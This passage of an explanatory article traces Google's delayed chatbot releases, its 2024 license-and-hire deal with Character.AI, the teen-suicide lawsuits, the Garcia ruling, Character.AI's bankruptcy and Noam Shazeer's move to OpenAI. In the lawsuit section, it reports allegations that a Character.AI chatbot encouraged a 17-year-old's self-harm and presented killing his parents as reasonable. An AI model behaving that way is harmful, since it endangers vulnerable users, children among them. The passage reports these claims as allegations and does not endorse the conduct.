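Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, gave the company's answer in testimony that October. He said it had been "not quite yet responsible" to put the technology in front of users "because of concerns about factuality and toxicity", and that Google had kept it "behind the covers" while gradually developing it. His explanation was more specific than the "various reasons" Google's spokesman had given for the earlier refusals, and he gave it in court, but he was defending his own division in a case that threatened it.

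Bard's quick release shows that Google had most of the technology ready, but it doesn't settle whether safety was the reason for the earlier refusals. A company worried about safety could have moved just as fast once it decided to accept more risk. The overruled evaluation is stronger evidence against Google's account. If safety had been the deciding factor, Google should have waited until its reviewers were satisfied, and in March 2023 they were not. This still doesn't prove that Google was protecting its advertising, because fear of embarrassment would also have kept LaMDA private until a competitor made waiting worse than a few bad headlines.

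Google was slower to change the search engine itself. In October 2023, seven months after opening Bard, it offered AI-written search answers only in the United States, India and Japan, and only to people who opted in. Both theories predict this, because wrong answers do more harm where people expect facts and because search brings in the advertising money.

Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had maintained monopolies in search and search text advertising through exclusive distribution agreements (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). The 286-page ruling did not rest on a delay in releasing AI, and Tech Policy Press counted only two mentions of ChatGPT in it. Google's defeat is therefore not evidence that it held back LaMDA to protect its monopoly.

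### Competition and safety review

Some critics objected more to how Google released Bard than to how long it had waited. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google manager and by then president of the Signal Foundation, told Bloomberg that AI ethics had "taken a back seat". Current and former employees said Google had told its safety and ethics staff not to get in the way of its generative AI products. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in those teams.

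Many of these employees were unnamed and unhappy, but the slides support their main point. Google created the Green Lane to speed up reviews in response to ChatGPT.

Google's review system was not strict even before December 2022. Two employees said that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except for sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children, and for some of Google's cloud business. If so, the AI Principles had never been a fixed test for chatbots. Executives had the same wide discretion when they refused to release Meena and LaMDA as when they approved Bard.

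### What Google's leaders said later

Pichai has mostly defended the decision to wait. In a February 2023 email, he told employees that some of Google's most successful products had not been first to market but had earned users' trust over time. NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* quotes him as giving "credit to OpenAI" for releasing a chatbot first, at Salesforce's annual Dreamforce conference on 16 October 2025. But he said that Google's own chatbot still had many problems and had not reached the point where "people would have been okay with Google putting out that product". He said ChatGPT's launch had excited him because he knew that "the window had shifted".

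Pichai conceded that OpenAI had won the race, but he did not say Google had made a mistake. His explanation concerned both how risky the chatbot was and what the public would accept from Google, which fits the evidence from 2023 better than safety alone.

He added that in a different world Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". There is some reason to doubt this. When a panel of Google executives met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's debut, the plans for the May 2023 conference included a third version of the restricted AI Test Kitchen app, but the reported plans do not mention a general-purpose public chatbot.

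Brin was much blunter two months later, at Stanford University's celebration of its engineering school's centenary, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) places in the week before 15 December. In the transcript of *Google Origins and AI Futures* (Brin, 2025), he says that Google "for sure messed up". He said it had not taken the Transformer seriously enough when its researchers published the design in 2017, had invested too little in computing power, and had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". He called OpenAI's decision to go ahead "a super smart insight".

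Brin admitted two mistakes, and only the second concerns the refusals. Releasing Meena or LaMDA would not by itself have given Google's researchers more chips, though Shazeer had hoped that a popular product would attract the money for them. Brin's phrase "dumb things" also suggests that Google feared embarrassment more than danger. But he had stepped back from daily management before Google turned down Meena, so he may not have known exactly why executives made each decision. Pichai was in charge throughout, so he is better informed but also has more reason to defend the decisions.

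Later in the same talk, a student asked Brin how to avoid repeating earlier mistakes. Brin gave the example of Google Glass, the company's computerised glasses, which he said he had tried to commercialise too quickly.

### Google's recovery

By the time Brin spoke, Google was recovering. In November 2025 Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, said he had used ChatGPT every day for three years but was abandoning it after two hours with Google's Gemini 3 (Smith, 2025, *‘I’m not going back’*). In February 2026 Fortune (2026) described a resurgence at the company, and Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, gave some of the credit to Brin's return to hands-on programming.

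Hassabis also spoke of a new "golden era" of discovery, but he was praising his own company, and Benioff was only one user. Their remarks suggest that waiting did not leave Google permanently behind in building AI models, but reveal little about what Google lost by waiting. It might have had many of ChatGPT's users if it had released a good chatbot first. Catching up also took resources that few companies have, and a smaller company that waited as long might never have recovered. Brin credited Google's long investment in research, its own AI chips and its very large data centres.

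## Character.AI: the founders' own release, the 2024 deal and its aftermath

De Freitas and Shazeer opened Character.AI to the public on 16 September 2022, three weeks after Google's restricted AI Test Kitchen and about eleven weeks before ChatGPT. Anyone could register and talk to its chatbots about almost anything.

### The product and its safeguards

Users could chat with characters such as Queen Elizabeth and Draco Malfoy from the Harry Potter books, or create their own (Goldman, 2024, *Google’s hiring of Character.AI’s founders is the latest sign*). To make a character, a user wrote a description in the character's own voice and a greeting, and could add sample conversations. The language model then replied in that role, much as LaMDA had spoken as Mount Everest after a single introductory line. Users could rate each reply from one to four stars, and the ratings influenced how the character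 behaved later.

The safeguards were light. A notice in the chat window told users that everything the characters said was made up, and the site filtered some explicit content. The minimum age in the United States was 13, but the company did not introduce a proper age-checking system until late 2025. Goldman writes that critics complained early on about weak policing, because users could create chatbots of Adolf Hitler and Saddam Hussein. After the company tightened its filters, critics turned to whether teenagers should be making friends with chatbots or using them as therapists. The notice did little about that problem, since a user can become dependent on a chatbot, as the LaMDA paper had warned, even while knowing that it is fictional.

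Character.AI had hundreds of thousands of interactions in its first three weeks. Its mobile app, launched in May 2023, had more than 1.7 million downloads within a week. By January 2024 the site had about 3.5 million visitors a day, most of them aged 16 to 30.

Shazeer's hope that a popular chatbot would pay for much larger language models was only partly fulfilled. Character.AI raised $43 million at the start and another $150 million in March 2023, in a round led by a16z that valued it at $1 billion although it had no revenue. In September 2023 it was reportedly discussing another investment, possibly from Google, at a valuation above $5 billion, but no deal followed. Meta and several start-ups launched their own AI characters, and training new models remained very expensive.

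### The deal of 2 August 2024

Google announced on 2 August 2024 that both founders were coming back. It did not buy Character.AI. The arrangement was a license-and-hire deal with four main parts:

- Google received a non-exclusive license to Character.AI's technology, so the start-up could go on using the technology and could license it to others.
- Google hired Shazeer, De Freitas and about 30 of the company's roughly 130 employees, mostly researchers.
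- Character.AI's investors gave up their shares for $88 each, about 2.5 times what a share had cost in the 2023 funding round.
- The company carried on without its founders. Its general counsel, Dominic Perella, became interim chief executive, and it planned to rely more on language models built by others.

If $88 a share was 2.5 times the 2023 price, when the company was valued at $1 billion, then the whole company was worth roughly $2.5 billion at the new price. This assumes that the number of shares had not changed since the 2023 funding round.

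Early press reports valued Character.AI at $2.5 billion. In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had paid $2.7 billion, and most later accounts repeat that number. Neither company published a price. The two figures may not be comparable, because Google's payment could also have included money to keep the start-up running.

Shazeer reportedly owned 30% to 40% of the company. At a company valuation of $2.5 billion, his stake would have been worth $750 million to $1 billion.

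### What Google was paying for

Officially, Google paid for the license. The Wall Street Journal found that people inside Google widely saw Shazeer's return as the main reason for the deal. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the agreement required him to go back to work at Google, which supports that view.

The license alone does not easily explain the price. By 2024 Google had its own large language models and far more computing power than Character.AI, so it had little obvious need to spend billions on shared rights to a small company's technology. Google presumably also valued the researchers who came with Shazeer, but there is no public breakdown of how much it paid for them, for Shazeer and for the license.

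Microsoft had made a similar deal in March 2024, when it hired much of the workforce of the start-up Inflection, including its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman. Companies must notify US regulators before they complete a large acquisition, but a license combined with job offers may not count as one, even if it leaves the start-up a much weaker competitor.

In May 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured the Character.AI deal to avoid a formal merger review. The inquiry was at an early stage and might not lead to any action. Google responded that it had no ownership stake in Character.AI, which remained a separate company. The department does not appear to have brought a case over the deal before Shazeer left Google again in June 2026, and it is unclear whether it formally closed the inquiry.

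### The lawsuits over harm to teenagers

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. She alleged that the service lacked proper safeguards for children and that its design encouraged them to keep using it.

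Families in other states, including Colorado, Texas and New York, brought similar cases. One concerned a 13-year-old girl in Colorado who died by suicide in November 2023. Another concerned a 17-year-old whose chatbot had allegedly encouraged self-harm and presented killing his parents as a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. The claims included negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product liability, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*.

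The families' lawyers argued that Google shared responsibility. They said De Freitas and Shazeer had developed the underlying technology while working on LaMDA, and had left because Google refused to release their chatbot. The lawyers could therefore argue that if Google had kept the chatbot private because it was dangerous, it knew of the danger when it later did business with the founders' company.

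Google replied that Character.AI was a separate company and that Google had not designed or managed its app or models. Character.AI expressed sorrow over Setzer's death and said it took safety seriously. In court, it argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered conversations with its chatbots.

The 2024 deal was a weak basis for blaming Google for the deaths. Google made it about six months after Setzer died and nine months after the girl in Colorado did, so the deal cannot have contributed to either death. At most, it could help show how close the two companies were. The connection through LaMDA came early enough to have contributed, but it was open to dispute. The founders brought their expertise with them, but Character.AI trained its own models, and Google published much of LaMDA's design in January 2022.

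The cases are also limited evidence of whether Google was right to refuse. Character.AI offered long-running relationships with invented characters to users as young as 13, which was different from what De Freitas and Shazeer had asked Google to allow. A public LaMDA might have caused similar harm, but that would have depended heavily on how Google designed it and which users it allowed.

### The 2025 ruling in Garcia v. Character Technologies

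Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Florida ruled in May 2025 on the defendants' requests to dismiss Garcia's case. At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim, so Conway did not decide whether a chatbot caused Setzer's death.

Conway dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress but allowed most of the case to continue. Her ruling on free speech attracted the most attention. She accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold, so early in the case, that the chatbot's output was speech. The company could have argued the point again later with more evidence.

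She also treated the app as a product for some claims. A company can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. Garcia could therefore pursue product liability claims about the app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not about the ideas a character expressed.

Google remained a defendant on the theory that it had supplied a component of the product and taken a substantial part in integrating it, and on the theory that it had knowingly helped Character Technologies cause harm. On the question of Google's knowledge, Conway cited Garcia's allegation that internal research at Google had found the technology too dangerous to launch.

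A trial might have tested that allegation. Garcia's lawyers could have demanded as evidence the internal reviews behind Google's refusals, which Google has never released. Those documents might have shown whether reviewers warned about emotional dependence or mainly worried about offensive and inaccurate replies.

### Limits on minors

Character.AI changed its service several times after Garcia sued. In December 2024 it introduced a separate model for users under 18, with stricter handling of violence and sex, and with filters on both users' messages and the chatbot's replies. It also added clearer disclaimers and a notice after an hour of continuous use. Some users complained that the characters had lost their personality.

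The company went much further on 29 October 2025, when it announced that it would end open-ended chats for everyone under 18 from 25 November and introduce a new system for checking ages (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Lawyers for the families doubted how well the company would enforce the ban, and worried about the effect on young users who would suddenly lose characters they had grown emotionally dependent on.

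Minors could still use the platform after the ban. In a complaint filed in January 2026, the Kentucky Attorney General pointed out that the ban covered only open-ended chat. The complaint alleges that a newer feature, Stories, let under-18s set up scenarios between AI characters that included explicit and romantic material. No court had ruled on that allegation when the company sought bankruptcy protection in October 2026.

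The company probably made these changes when it did more because of the lawsuits and pressure from regulators than because it had learned something new about the risks. Before August 2024, critics had raised concerns about teenagers using the chatbots as friends and therapists, and the company had published a minimum age, so it knew that minors were among its users.

### The settlement of January 2026

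On 7 January 2026, court filings showed that Google and Character.AI had agreed in principle to settle Garcia's lawsuit and several others. The filings disclosed no terms, and Nolan found no admission of liability in them. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

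Companies may settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, so the agreement does not show that Google accepted the families' account of LaMDA. It also leaves Google's defence untested, because no court decided whether Character.AI's chatbots caused the deaths or whether Google shared responsibility for them.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

After the settlement, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and began looking for a buyer under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that it would close the platform if it received no suitable bid.

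Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company said in its court filings that its business would have been unsustainable even without its legal costs. It had spent heavily on running the chatbots and earned too little from them, and attempts to make the product cheaper to run had not fixed this. The company's failure is therefore poor evidence that safety problems alone can make a chatbot company fail. It does suggest that paying for bigger models with a popular product, as Shazeer had planned, was harder than he had expected, although he was no longer there to carry out the plan.

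The company announced the results of its auction on 2 December. A firm called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million for the brand, apps and AI models. Disney, which a year earlier had ordered Character.AI to stop using its characters, bid $20 million for a non-exclusive license to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Business Insider had reported in October that Disney was also paying $60 million to hire 66 employees, which looks like a smaller version of Google's deal.

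The two winning bids total about $52 million, roughly a fiftieth of the value implied by the $88 share price. The comparison is imperfect because the company had spent two years under legal pressure and had already licensed its technology to Google. But it fits the view that much of what Google paid for in 2024 left with the founders.

The users' conversations were also up for sale. Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) reports that attorneys general from 42 states moved to block the sale over children's privacy. The attorneys general counted more than 21 million American accounts with sensitive chat histories, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company responded that the buyer would keep the platform running and would not receive the accounts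 or data of anyone under 18. The court scheduled a hearing on the sales for 7 and 8 December 2026.

### The founders back at Google

Later in August 2024, Google made Shazeer a technical co-lead of Gemini, its main family of AI models, alongside Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals. He also became a vice president of engineering. Dey and Cai (2026), in *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*, write that he has received credit as a key figure in helping Gemini close the gap with ChatGPT. Hundreds of other people worked on Gemini, so it is hard to say how much of its progress was due to him.

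De Freitas had a less prominent role. He was a research scientist at Google DeepMind in January 2026, according to Nolan. Dey and Cai's report on Shazeer's departure that June does not mention De Freitas leaving with him. He may well still be at Google, but no more recent source confirms his position.

### Shazeer's move to OpenAI

On 17 June 2026, less than two years after the deal, Shazeer announced that he was leaving Google for OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he had wanted to work with Shazeer since the company's earliest days and that it had "only" taken ten years. Shazeer was hired to lead research on model architecture, the basic design of the networks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal*.

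Shazeer gave no reason for leaving in his announcement. He said he was excited to join OpenAI and proud of his colleagues at Google and what they had built together. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint* also quotes him as calling it "a difficult decision to move on". Google thanked him for his contributions and did not explain his departure either.

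*谷歌Transformer之父跳槽OpenAI，沙泽尔究竟在想什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, argues that Google's bureaucracy drove Shazeer out for a second time. It says new conversational products at Google still had to pass reviews by several departments, which could take months, and that OpenAI's habit of releasing products quickly suited him better. It also says Google had deleted controversial comments he made internally and restricted his posting.

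The first of these explanations resembles what Shazeer said about his departure in 2021. By 2026, however, Google had been releasing chatbots to the public for three years, and he was one of the people in charge of the models behind them, so his old complaint that he couldn't launch anything would have been much harder to make.

A strong market for researchers may be enough to explain Shazeer's departure. Two days after his announcement, John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for his work at Google DeepMind, said he was leaving for Anthropic. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) links that week's departures to growing competition for talent, when many AI developers believed artificial general intelligence was near.
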